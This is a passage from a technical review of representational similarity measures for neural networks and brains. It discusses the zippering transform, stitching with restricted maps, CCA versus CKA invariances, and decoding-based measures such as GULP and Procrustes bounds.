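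Softplus keeps the information but compresses it. A's second neuron now has activations of 0.31 and 0.13, so a difference of 1 in the pre-activation has become a difference of 0.19. Between pre-activations of 4 and 5, the same difference would become 0.99. A linear map scales both differences by the same factor, so it can't undo the compression.

Yamins and Nayebi infer that the linear match returns in the next layer because that layer's weights nearly remove the directions in which the networks differ. An invertible weight matrix could not restore the match, because it would leave the column space unchanged. If they are right, much of the disagreement between two sets of activations is in signals that the next layer hardly uses.

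### Undoing the activation function

The effect suggests a map in three steps. It inverts the softplus to recover the source network's pre-activations, applies a fitted linear map W to predict the target's pre-activations, and applies the softplus again:

ŷ = σ(W σ⁻¹(x)), with σ⁻¹(x) = ln(eˣ − 1).

Thobani and colleagues call this the zippering transform, and it explained substantially more variance than ridge regression. To see how much room for improvement remained, they trained a seven-layer network on a million response patterns to predict one simulated animal's responses from another's. The network did not do substantially better than the zippering transform.

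When W is invertible, these maps form a group, since composing two gives σW₂W₁σ⁻¹, which has the same form. Ignoring them is equivalent to ignoring every invertible linear map of the pre-activations. Anyone who has an artificial network's pre-activations can therefore skip the three steps and apply a measure such as CCA directly to the pre-activations. Neuroscientists usually can't, because they record firing rates, which correspond to activations, and a neuron's summed inputs are hard to measure.

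For brains, the activation function is also unknown, so Thobani and colleagues used an approximate version. It replaces the inverse softplus with a power transformation that makes each neuron's responses closer to a normal distribution, and the final softplus with an exponential. On the simulated animals, it beat ridge regression by a smaller margin than the exact version did. ReLU has no inverse, so Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues used a different nonlinear map for their networks, which predicts which target neurons are active and then applies ridge regression to those neurons. It did only slightly better than plain ridge regression.

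The definition of strictness cannot rank every pair of transform classes. Neither the zippering transform class nor the class of all linear maps of the activations contains the other, so neither is stricter. A population could have two accurate classes that do not contain each other, and no single smallest one. In practice, Thobani and colleagues use a further test to compare candidates.

### Strict maps, flexible maps and specificity

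The test asks whether a class of maps makes the same layer look alike across networks while keeping different layers apart. For one layer in one network, let a be its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other networks and b its average dissimilarity to all other layers. The silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and its mean over layers and networks measures what Thobani and colleagues call specificity.

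A class can be too strict or too flexible, as some invented values show. If little looks similar under a strict class, with a = 0.7 and b = 0.9, the score is 0.22. If everything looks alike under a flexible class, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the score is 0.67. A class that avoids both problems, with a = 0.1 and b = 0.6, scores 0.83.

In the simulated population, soft matching had lower specificity than ridge regression because it found too little similarity between copies of the same layer. It even scored the neighbouring layers 2 and 3 as less similar than layers 2 and 4. The seven-layer network reduced the separation between layers and scored below the exact zippering transform, which did best. But it scored slightly above ridge regression, so this experiment is weaker evidence against flexible maps than against strict ones. Soft matching's low score does not depend on averaging over all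 other layers, because it also scored below ridge regression in *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2024), where b was the dissimilarity to only the most similar other layer.

If every pair of networks differs under a measure, that measure can't identify anything, so these results count against a common view that strict measures are better at identifying mechanisms and flexible ones are only better at prediction.

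### Mice and people

Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison on recordings from animals and people.

| Population | Data | Most accurate class | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated animals | 10,000 images | exact zippering | exact zippering highest, soft matching below ridge |
| 31 mice | 118 stimuli shown 50 times, 6 visual areas | approximate zippering | soft matching below ridge and zippering |
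| People (fMRI) | 1,000 images, 7 visual areas | ridge, with approximate zippering close behind | ridge highest, soft matching lowest |

On the human data, Thobani and colleagues also tried regressions that push most weights to zero, which are stricter than ridge regression but looser than soft matching. These lost both accuracy and specificity. The 1,000 images available were too few to train a very flexible network for comparison, so the human results do not test very flexible mappings.

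The mouse result is tentative. The recordings cover 118 stimuli and about 50 neurons per area in each mouse, but Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues had estimated that measuring the differences between mice takes at least 500 stimuli and 300 neurons from the same small patch of cortex. Thobani and colleagues therefore pooled the other mice to predict each held-out mouse, which puts soft matching at a disadvantage. Soft matching has to use every source neuron equally, so when there are many more source neurons than targets, it must average good matches with poor ones, while regression can give the poor ones little or no weight.

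Thobani and colleagues did not pool the human data, and soft matching did badly on them too. But two people's voxels do not divide the cortex at corresponding points, so we should expect some linear mixing between them even if their neurons match well. The simulated networks have neither problem and provide the clearest evidence that permutations are too small a class.

Fitting maps in both directions also affects how well a measure tells models apart. In comparisons between models and mouse brains, soft matching separated four candidate models better when predicting the brain from the model, but worse when predicting the model from the brain. When both directions were averaged, the methods were about equal. A model can contain every signal in the brain plus many others, and only predicting the model from the brain reveals the extra signals.

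Khosla and Williams found that soft matching distinguished image networks that linear regression ranked alike. When Thobani and colleagues repeated the comparison, ridge regression in both directions between model and brain separated the networks more than soft matching did. Their noise correction covers the voxels only when the voxels are the prediction targets, so noisy recordings can lower scores when the brain is used to predict the model. A wide separation between models also doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

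### Stitching with restricted maps

Prediction treats every neuron's variance as equally important, even when later layers don't use it, while stitching tests only what those layers do use. Godfrey and colleagues used stitching to test how much of the difference between ReLU networks comes from permuting neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, the transformations that make up the ReLU layer's symmetry group.

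One experiment used 32 pairs of small convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds to an accuracy of about 91.3%. Both networks in each pair were frozen and stitched together at a ReLU layer, and only the connecting map was trained. The map treated all image positions alike and could only mix, reorder or rescale the layer's n channels, each of which is one filter's output over the whole image. The stitching penalty is the average accuracy of the two original networks minus the accuracy of the stitched one.

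| Map allowed | Continuous parameters | With 256 channels | Stitching penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any linear map | n² | 65,536 | close to zero |
| Linear map of rank r | 2nr − r² | 511 for r = 1; 2,032 for r = 4 | significantly higher than for the ReLU group |
| Permutation with positive rescaling | n | 256 | under 10 percentage points in all but one layer |

A map of rank r passes on only r independent combinations of the channels. Even a rank-1 map has more continuous parameters than the ReLU group, yet it did worse. This count leaves out the ReLU group's choice among n! orderings, but Godfrey and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they compared the sizes of the two sets with the orderings included. The number of parameters therefore does not explain why the ReLU group works. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to low-rank maps, since they discard most of the signal and a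 permutation discards none.

The penalty for the ReLU group increased through the third of the four ReLU layers, then fell at the fourth. Consistent with this, Godfrey and colleagues' permutation-based Procrustes similarity, which uses no labels or later layers, fell from 0.62 to 0.51 to 0.44 over the first three layers, then rose to 0.49 at the fourth.

The remaining gap between the ReLU group and unrestricted linear maps shows that the neurons of one network are not just reordered and rescaled copies of the other's. Some signals carried by a single neuron in one network are probably spread over several in the other. The gap may overstate this difference, because the best permutation is hard to find. Godfrey and colleagues trained a blend of permutations by gradient descent and rounded it to a single permutation at the end, so a better one may exist. The comparison also includes no orthogonal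 maps, so it doesn't show whether a rotation would close the gap.

Results in other architectures depended on where the researchers joined the networks. In ResNet20, which has residual connections, the ReLU group beat rank-1 maps outside the residual blocks but did worse than every other kind of map inside them. In image transformers, the ReLU group had large penalties at the end of each block, where no activation function follows the last linear layer. These poor results agree with the theory, which gives no reason to expect the ReLU symmetries inside residual blocks or at the ends of transformer blocks.

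Linear maps had a near-zero penalty, yet ridge regression predicted the simulated animals' activations only moderately well. These results come from different architectures, but the zippering effect suggests how both can hold. If the next layer nearly removes the signals on which two networks disagree, a linear map can miss those signals and still preserve accuracy.

### When a linear match implies matching neurons

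Yamins and Nayebi argue that the choice between linear maps and permutations should matter less as tasks get harder. Their theorem shows that if two networks match up to an affine map at two adjacent layers, their individual neurons match too. The affine matches must be exact on every input of the task, and the theorem covers only neurons that the task uses. It also holds for softplus networks, which have no creases, because the curvature of each neuron plays the same role. Matched neurons in these networks must have equal pre-activations, with no rescaling.

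The guaranteed share of matched neurons is m(ε)/d, where d is the layer's width and m(ε) is the smallest number of neurons a network of the given architecture can use to reduce the loss to ε. This number measures the task's difficulty. If the task needs all d neurons, the affine map can only pair neurons and rescale them.

Trained networks never match exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove an approximate version. The share of neurons that match with accuracy θ is at least

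m(ε)/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d),

where ω₁ and ω₂ are the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, W contains the second network's weights between them, and κ is a positive constant that depends on θ and on the set of networks considered. Nobody has calculated κ for a real architecture, so the bound does not yet say how good a linear fit has to be.

The theorem that assumes a match only at the final layer requires minimal networks, in which no neuron in a layer is redundant given the others. It also allows exceptions on a set of weights with probability zero, which can be ignored only if training does not steer networks towards them. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it would, but they leave the question open. In the approximate version of the theorem, an error at the final layer can grow with each layer back towards the input. If each of five layers can double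 the error, the squared error can grow by a factor of 1,024.

If these assumptions hold, the empirical rule gives a small group. Every affine map that relates two networks in the population then matches their neurons one to one, so permutations with rescaling are enough for ReLU networks, and permutations alone are enough for softplus networks. A linear measure and a matching measure would both rate such networks as alike, which is why Yamins and Nayebi call the search for the right metric "a bit moot".

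That conclusion does not extend to CKA or representational similarity analysis, because duplicated neurons affect both. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing this redundancy before comparing. They also exclude a transformer's residual stream, where two models can match linearly without sharing axes. The theorem extends to the MLP's hidden layer and, in an adapted form, to attention heads.

The experiments suggest that real networks do not meet the theorem's assumptions. Soft matching predicted the simulated animals much less accurately than linear maps did, and the ReLU group left a gap in stitching. If the theorem is right, either the linear match in these networks is too rough or many of their neurons are unused or redundant.

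Yamins and Nayebi expect m(ε)/d to be moderate or high in practice, because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added neurons are useful. This evidence is indirect, since a smaller model may do worse because training failed to find good weights, even though they exist. Yamins and Nayebi recommend measuring the ratio by pruning neurons or retraining narrower networks.

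### Which population, and which areas?

The empirical rule could be called circular because its result depends on the population. If the population is one network and copies of it with reordered neurons, the rule yields permutations. Adding copies with a rotated residual stream yields rotations as well. Applying the rule also requires knowing which responses should match. Accuracy is a score between subjects for the same brain area, and specificity penalizes a class that makes different areas look alike, so both assume a division into areas. If neuroscientists made that division by comparing responses, they had already used some notion of similarity.

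In *Inter-animal transforms as a guide to model-brain comparison*, Sagastuy Brena, Nayebi and colleagues (2023) explicitly assume similarity within a species. They expect the same brain area to work in much the same way in different animals because findings in neuroscience should generalize across animals, and they look for the maps that make this similarity most evident. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that differences between random seeds may not resemble differences between brains. They are somewhat reassured by the mouse results, in which the candidate classes ranked in largely the same order as in the simulation.

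They reply that the method does not need areas to be defined in advance. With enough data, searching for the strictest class of transforms that is still accurate would reveal groups of neurons that correspond across animals, and these groups could refine or replace the known areas. They have not yet run this search and have compared only a handful of existing classes, using known areas. They expect it to favour a class between soft matching and the full zippering transform, one that allows linear mixing only within certain subspaces.

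The premise makes part of the result circular, because a researcher who chooses the maps that make animals look alike can't then cite those maps as evidence that animals are alike. The approach can still fail on the data, either because every class of maps predicts poorly across animals or because the accurate classes don't distinguish between areas. Neither happened in the simulated networks or the human recordings. Comparing a new model with the population isn't circular, because the model wasn't used to choose the maps.

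Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, use the differences between animals as a benchmark for models. A model passes their test if its distances from the animals are not systematically larger than the animals' distances from one another. They do not claim that the differences between animals determine a single measure. The user chooses the measure, and each choice defines a separate test. They recommend the sharpest class of maps that suits the scientific question.

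Artificial networks have no natural population comparable to a species. Networks that differ only in their random seeds may require a smaller class of maps than networks with different designs. They also have an obvious correspondence between layers, which networks of different depths lack. A class estimated from such networks therefore gives a baseline for the variation between training runs, but a model may fall outside it only because its architecture is different.

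## Should every invertible linear map be ignored?

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) took the position that a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map, as CCA does. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) argued that it should change when a map stretches some directions more than others, as CKA and the Procrustes distance do. When Godfrey and colleagues stitched two trained networks together with an unrestricted linear map, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals.

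### The next layer can absorb the map

Raghu and colleagues treat a layer as its column space, which invertible linear maps preserve. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) consider this invariance suitable for neural networks because a layer's activations typically pass through an affine map before the network uses them.

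Kornblith and colleagues credit the argument to Raghu and colleagues and spell it out. If the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where β is its bias, we can replace X by XA and W by A⁻¹W. Since

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW,

the next layer's output does not change.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied an invertible linear map to the hidden activations of a small handwritten-digit classifier and put the inverse map into the final weights. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two inputs changed by 0.13 on average. The mean Jaccard overlap between each input's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change (the neighbours in both lists divided by those in either) was 0.72, so one or two neighbours in ten were different. Cain concludes that researchers should either use quantities that no invertible linear map changes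 or state which coordinates they have chosen.

The absorption argument still leaves open whether the architecture could produce the mapped activations, which a ReLU layer usually can't.

### More neurons than inputs

The first objection is a theorem showing that a measure invariant to every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between some representations. Let X and Y be activation matrices of rank n, with n inputs as rows and p ≥ n neurons as columns. If a measure s is invariant to invertible linear maps of its first argument, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z.

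To prove it, Kornblith and colleagues add p − n rows to X, independent of each other and perpendicular to the existing rows. This gives an invertible square matrix X′, and the same step turns Y into Y′. Let A = X′⁻¹Y′. Then A is invertible and X′A = Y′. The first n rows of this equation are XA = Y, so

s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

If the measure ignores such maps of both arguments, every pair of these matrices gets the same score as a matrix compared with itself.

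Here is a case with three inputs and three neurons.

| Input | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| Cat 2 | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Truck | (0, 0, 4) | (4, 0, 0) |

In the first network, the two cats are a distance of 1 apart, and the truck is more than 5 away from both. In the second, cat 2 is next to the truck, and cat 1 is far from both. The matrix A with rows (1, ¼, 0), (−4, −1, 4) and (1, 0, 0) maps the first network's activations to the second's. For cat 1, for example, 4 × (1, ¼, 0) + 1 × (−4, −1, 4) = (0, 0, 4). The determinant of A is 1, so A is invertible, and no measure that ignores all invertible linear maps can distinguish the two networks. After centering, there are two canonical correlations, both equal to 1, whereas linear CKA is 0.28.

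Centering also makes the problem start one neuron earlier, at n − 1 neurons, because the entries of every centered column sum to zero.

Scores become unreliable well before that point. If two layers contain independent random numbers, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is the width of the wider layer divided by n − 1. Two unrelated layers of 500 neurons therefore score about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and 0.05 on 10,000. The review *Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2024) reports a simulation of independent data in which the sample correlations are far from their true value of zero. The squared correlations approach zero in proportion to 1/n. The limiting distribution in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis* (2023) requires the sum of the two widths to be less than n. When the sum exceeds n, the two column spaces must share some directions, so some correlations equal 1 whatever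 the data.

The theorem therefore describes a sampling problem. A map that fits three pictures exactly may fail on a fourth, and the obvious remedy is to use more inputs. Kornblith and colleagues object that some convolutional networks have more neurons in a layer than there are training examples, and that it would be odd for a similarity measure to need more data than training did. For such layers, Raghu and colleagues suggest counting each image position as a separate row when comparing the same layer in two networks. With 10,000 images and an 8 × 8 grid, this gives 640,000 rows. The columns are then the layer's filters, usually a few hundred at most. Filters respond similarly at neighbouring positions, so these rows add less information than 640,000 independent ones would.

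A second remedy is to penalize large weights when fitting the map. Kornblith and colleagues show that a penalized form of CCA, suitably normalized, approaches linear CKA as the penalty grows. They don't recommend it, because tuning the penalty takes a lot of computation and makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. Another option is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others, so that chance alignments no longer raise the score.

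The theorem still applies to both methods when there are more neurons than inputs. Many maps then fit perfectly, and selecting one with small weights makes the result depend on the scale of the directions, so the measure is no longer invariant to stretching. With enough inputs, held-out CCA can remain invariant to all invertible linear maps.

Measures that ignore only rotations also suffer from small samples. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that CKA is sensitive to the ratio of neurons to inputs and can be spuriously high. Researchers can estimate and correct this bias, but the theorem implies that a fully invariant measure has no signal for a correction to recover.

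### Training depends on stretching

The second objection is that stretching the inputs changes how fast gradient descent learns. In a linear model with squared error and a learning rate η, each step multiplies the remaining error along an input direction with variance λ by 1 − ηλ. If η is 0.5 and two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01, ten steps leave 0.1% of the error along the first and 95% along the second. Stretching the second direction tenfold makes the model learn both equally fast, while rotating the inputs doesn't change the speed of learning.

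Kornblith and colleagues add that the scale of the inputs can affect which solution training reaches, if training stops early or the model has more parameters than it needs. They cite the popularity of batch normalization, which rescales each neuron during training, as further evidence that scale matters. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) also doubts that a measure should ignore batch normalization, because this invertible linear map changes how a network behaves. However, batch normalization changes a trained network's output only if the next layer's weights do not compensate for it.

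This objection concerns how a network learned its representation, or how it would learn from further training, rather than what the finished network does. It matters for predicting how two networks will respond to fine-tuning, but has little bearing on whether they make the same information available to later layers. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam favours particular axes, so for networks trained with Adam the same reasoning would count against ignoring rotations.

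### Scale is reproducible and useful

The third objection is empirical. Kornblith and colleagues took two image classifiers trained from different random weights and plotted the test images along the two directions of greatest variance in the same intermediate layer of each, and the plots looked alike. Distances between inputs depend mostly on these high-variance directions, so the distances are also similar across networks. Distances between activations are also useful in practice. Style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, relies on them.

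A measure that ignores every invertible linear map gives the same score whether the directions two networks share have high or low variance. Suppose two networks each have two uncorrelated directions, with variances in the ratio 9 to 1, and share only one of them. CCA is 0.5 whether they share the high-variance direction or the low-variance one. Linear CKA is 0.99 in the first case and 0.01 in the second, but this doesn't establish whether low-variance directions deserve so little weight.

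Researchers working on CCA-based measures also found that they needed to account for scale. Raghu and colleagues considered many low-variance directions to be mostly noise, so their method, SVCCA, applies CCA only to the leading components that together explain 99% of the variance. Morcos and colleagues observed that many canonical correlations kept changing after a network's performance had settled. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original activations.

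Both changes give up exact linear invariance. Stretching can move a direction into or out of the set SVCCA keeps to explain 99% of the variance. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) reports SVCCA scores of 0.97 to 0.99, instead of 1, between a layer and a copy with its features rescaled. PWCCA still gives 1 because every correlation is 1, so the weights make no difference. But rescaling a layer's features can change its PWCCA score with another network.

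The evidence on scale is stronger than the argument from training because it shows a real agreement between networks that CCA misses. But that agreement doesn't make scale part of a network's function. The same is true of neuron axes, which separately trained networks partly share even where the function doesn't require it.

### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues also proposed a test. They trained ten copies of a small 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer, they searched every other copy for the most similar layer and counted the match as correct if that layer was in the same position. They left out the output layer, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time.

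| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA without its normalization | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

This result did much to establish CKA, but it does not isolate the effect of linear invariance. If every filter counts once per image position, the widest layers have 16,384 neurons, fewer than the 50,000 training images used in the comparison, so the theorem did not apply. But an unrelated layer would still have a mean squared correlation of about 0.33 with the widest layers by chance. A narrow layer could therefore match a wide layer better than it matched its own counterpart, which may be why one version of CCA did worse than guessing.

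A second experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. It compared ten transformer encoders trained for translation, each with 12 sublayers of equal width, on 75,804 tokens. Every measure did far better than chance. The researchers read the activations at four places in the sublayer. Depending on the place, mean squared CCA found 88% to 95% of the matches and linear CKA found 74% to 96%. CCA did better at three of the four. So a measure can ignore every invertible linear map and still match layers, at least when the layers have equal width and there are many inputs.

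CKA did better than CCA at the remaining place, just after a learned gain rescales each coordinate. CKA found 78.6% of the matches before the gain and 95.6% after it, while CCA found 87.8% in both places. The gains evidently help to identify the sublayer. But folding them into the next weight matrix would leave the network's function unchanged, and CKA would lose this advantage.

The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, instead checked whether measures track functional differences between networks, such as differences in how accurately a simple classifier can predict a property from a layer. They first compared BERT language models trained from different seeds. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two models differed more than the seventh layer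 differed from any other layer of its own model. CKA avoided this problem but did not detect the deletion of most low-variance directions. Across the language benchmarks, the average rank correlations with functional differences were 0.58 for Procrustes, 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA, which are too close to settle the dispute.

Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, consider the choice of measure still open because researchers rarely have an independent standard for the right answer. To compare speech models, they used the acoustic arrangement of vowels as that standard. Changing which vowels they included shifted the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average, more than twice the 0.0545 advantage of pretrained models that they wanted to measure. All three of their measures ignore rotations, so the study doesn't test linear invariance, but it shows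 how much the choice of inputs can matter.

### Rotations and one overall scale

Ignoring orthogonal maps and isotropic scaling became the usual compromise. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes CKA as a dominant tool for comparing deep networks, and *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) attributes CKA's popularity to its having these two invariances without needing SVCCA's truncation step.

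There are several reasons to ignore orthogonal maps. These maps include the permutations, which any comparison between separate networks has to ignore. They also preserve distances, so a measure that ignores them can still distinguish representations when neurons outnumber inputs. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if the starting weights are drawn with no preferred direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of gradient-descent training runs unchanged. The argument from function is weaker, since it supports ignoring all rotations in a residual stream with RMSNorm but, among orthogonal maps, only permutations in a ReLU hidden layer.

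Kornblith and colleagues say little more about isotropic scaling than that they expect a measure to ignore it, but their other arguments support ignoring it. Multiplying all inputs of the linear model by c multiplies every variance by c², and dividing the learning rate by c² restores the original course of training. No single learning rate can undo a stretch that differs across directions. Enlarging one layer's activations in a ReLU network and shrinking the next layer's weights to match also leaves the output unchanged. In the layer-matching test, removing CKA's normalization reduced its accuracy at identifying corresponding layers from 99.3% to 22.2%, because the unnormalized version gives high scores to any layer with large activations.

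Another reason for the compromise is that adding any other invertible linear map to the group means ignoring all of them. In two dimensions, suppose a measure ignores rotations, isotropic scaling and the doubling of one direction. It then also ignores doubling a direction, rotating, and doubling again. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest is 4 if both doublings act on the same direction and 1 if they act on perpendicular ones, and intermediate angles give every ratio in between. Repeating the steps gives any ratio, and with rotations before and after, that covers every invertible linear map. The same holds in higher dimensions.

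A researcher who wants to ignore all rotations and overall scale must therefore ignore either every unequal stretch or none. The partial whitening of Williams and colleagues reduces the effect of stretching on the score, but only full whitening makes the measure invariant to a larger group.

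## What can a later layer or a linear decoder read from a representation?

The arguments for CCA and CKA start with a set of transformations the measure should ignore. One can instead start with a readout, such as a later layer or a fitted decoder, and count two representations as alike if it produces the same outputs from both. The choice of readout then determines the invariance.

A linear decoder predicts a target, one number per input, as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant. If the size of its weights w is neither limited nor penalized, it can make the same predictions from activations X and XA for any invertible matrix A, because replacing w with A⁻¹w cancels A. The next layer can compensate for A in the same way.

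A penalty on the decoder's weights shrinks the group. If the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, it changes from ‖w‖² to ‖A⁻¹w‖², and the two are equal for every w only if A is orthogonal. If the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which favours decoders that use few neurons, only permutations, sign changes and their combinations leave it unchanged. With either penalty or none, the decoder's constant term absorbs any translation.

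### The decoding objective

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, turn this idea into a formula that covers several existing measures. Let X have n inputs and centered columns, and let z be a column of n target values. The decoder's weights maximize

(1/n) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀG(X)w.

The first term rewards predictions Xw that line up with the target. The second is a penalty, usually with

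G(X) = aC + bI, where C = XᵀX/n

is the covariance matrix of the neurons. Written out, wᵀG(X)w equals (a/n)‖Xw‖² + b‖w‖². In a brain, the part with a would be the energy cost of an active readout neuron, and the part with b the cost of building and maintaining strong synapses. With a = 1 the solution is that of ridge regression with penalty b, and with b = 0 as well it is ordinary least squares.

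Setting the gradient to zero gives (1/n)Xᵀz = G(X)w, so the best weights and the resulting predictions are

w* = (1/n) G(X)⁻¹Xᵀz and Xw* = K_X z, with K_X = (1/n) X G(X)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The matrix K_X turns any target into the best prediction that the decoder can make from X. A second network with activations Y has its own weights v* and its own matrix K_Y. The inner product of the two predictions measures how well the decoders agree on one target:

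(Xw*)ᵀ(Yv*) = zᵀK_X K_Y z.

Most representations serve many tasks, so Harvey and colleagues average over random targets z. The average agreement between the two predictions is tr(K_X K_Y K_z), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and K_z is the expected value of zzᵀ. If the targets for different inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, K_z is the identity. The average agreement is then tr(K_X K_Y), and the average squared difference between the predictions is ‖K_X − K_Y‖².

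### How the penalty determines the measure

K_X has the same eigenvectors as the Gram matrix of the centered activations but weights them differently. A direction along which the activations have variance s has weight s/(as + b) in K_X.

| Measure | a | b | Weight of a direction with variance s | Linear maps ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1 | 0 | 1 | all invertible ones |
| GULP | 1 | λ | s/(s + λ) | orthogonal |
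| Linear CKA | 0 | any positive number | s/b | orthogonal, isotropic scaling |

CCA and CKA also divide the average agreement by the size of each network's predictions, which turns it into a cosine. In CKA, this division cancels b and the overall scale of the activations. The CCA entry assumes layers of equal width with invertible covariance matrices. GULP uses the distance ‖K_X − K_Y‖ instead of a cosine. The partial whitening of Williams and colleagues also belongs to this family, with a = 1 − α and b = α, where α is between 0 and 1.

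The last column follows from the formula for K_X. For an orthogonal matrix R, G(XR) = RᵀG(X)R, so

K_XR = (1/n) XR · RᵀG(X)⁻¹R · RᵀXᵀ = K_X.

If b is positive, the weight s/(as + b) increases with s, so one can recover every s and the whole Gram matrix from K_X. Two layers of equal width with the same K_X therefore differ only by an orthogonal map. If b is zero, every direction has the same weight, whatever its variance, so one can recover only the column space from K_X.

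In the earlier example with four inputs, the centered rows were (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Here are the predictions for the target (1, −1, 1, −1), before and after doubling the second neuron.

| Penalty | From the original layer | After doubling | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 0 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 |
| a = 1, b = 0.5 | (0.8, −0.8, 0.5, −0.5) | (0.8, −0.8, 0.8, −0.8) | 0.97 |
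| a = 0, b = 1 | (2, −2, 0.5, −0.5) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 0.86 |

The first and last cosines equal the CCA and CKA scores from the earlier table. They match the averages over all targets because this target depends equally on both neurons.

CKA corresponds to a decoder with a = 0, whose weights are w* = Xᵀz/(nb). Each neuron's weight is therefore proportional to its covariance with the target, regardless of what the other neurons contribute. If a layer contains two copies of a neuron, both get the full weight, whereas a regression would divide the weight between them. Few people would fit such a decoder on purpose, although ridge regression approaches it, up to scale, as the penalty grows. The decoding view therefore helps interpret CKA, but it is not a strong reason to prefer CKA to a measure based on ordinary ridge regression.

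### GULP

In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used ridge regression to define a distance between representations. They were motivated by transfer learning, in which people fit a simple model to an existing network's representation for a new task. They first center each representation and scale it to a total variance of 1, so the distance ignores translation and isotropic scaling. They prove that the distance is zero only if the two representations have the same width and an orthogonal map turns one into the other.

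GULP is defined as the largest difference between the two ridge predictions over all targets of at most unit size. The formula used to compute it instead sums the squared eigenvalues of K_X − K_Y, while this worst case depends only on the largest. The sum matches the average over random targets in Harvey and colleagues, and it is an upper bound on the worst case. A small GULP distance therefore guarantees that no unit-sized target gets very different predictions, as long as the decoders use the same penalty λ.

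Kornblith and colleagues rejected a penalized form of CCA partly because nothing determined the penalty, λ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues reply that a prediction task gives λ a clear meaning, and that varying it is useful because larger values group networks into coarser clusters. This answer works best for researchers who already know which penalty the later decoders will have. Others have to justify their choice of λ separately, because it determines how much low-variance directions count.

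### Random targets and real tasks

If targets are uncorrelated, two almost identical photographs of the same cat get unrelated target values. This is unlike most real tasks, where similar inputs have similar answers. Harvey and colleagues describe how to relax the assumption by drawing targets that vary smoothly over the inputs, which gives K_z nonzero off-diagonal entries.

Which changes the measure ignores depends on how many independent targets there are. If K_z has full rank, the average squared difference is zero only when K_X = K_Y, so the measure ignores the same changes as before but weights the remaining differences differently. With few targets, K_z has lower rank and the measure also ignores differences that don't affect those targets. Suppose the only task in the four-input example is to tell the first input from the second, with target (1, −1, 0, 0). Doubling the second neuron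 then makes no difference to any of the three decoders.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2025), in *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics Through Linear Decoding*, replaced the random targets with the responses of individual voxels in a person's V4, an area of visual cortex, to 1,000 photographs. They compared 56 trained and untrained image networks by how similar their predictions of these responses were. The trained networks formed clusters much like those that CKA gives, which suggests that CKA is a reasonable default when the relevant targets are unknown. The evidence is a visual comparison of two plots, and V4 voxels are a fairly mild departure from random targets because V4 responds to many properties of an image.

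Comparing representations on a single task can give a different result. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian (2025) decoded a classification decision for each image from network activations and from recordings in monkey visual cortex, then correlated the decisions image by image. The correlation between two networks was about as high as between two monkeys, but the correlation between a network and a monkey was lower. Training networks to resist adversarial images, which have small changes designed to cause errors, greatly increased the correlation between networks but didn't increase their correlation with monkeys. Pre-training on larger datasets didn't increase the correlation with monkeys either.

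### Bounds on the Procrustes distance

The Procrustes distance is not an average over decoders, but Harvey and colleagues prove that it constrains one. Let D² be the average squared difference between the two decoders' predictions, for uncorrelated targets. Let P be the Procrustes distance between the normalized representations XG(X)^(−1/2)/√n and YG(Y)^(−1/2)/√n. If the penalty is scaled so that K_X and K_Y each have trace 1, then

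P⁴/R ≤ D² ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R.

R is the participation ratio of K_X − K_Y, which measures how many directions the difference is spread over. It equals the squared sum of the absolute eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares. If m eigenvalues have the same nonzero size and the rest are zero, R is m. Its minimum here is 2.

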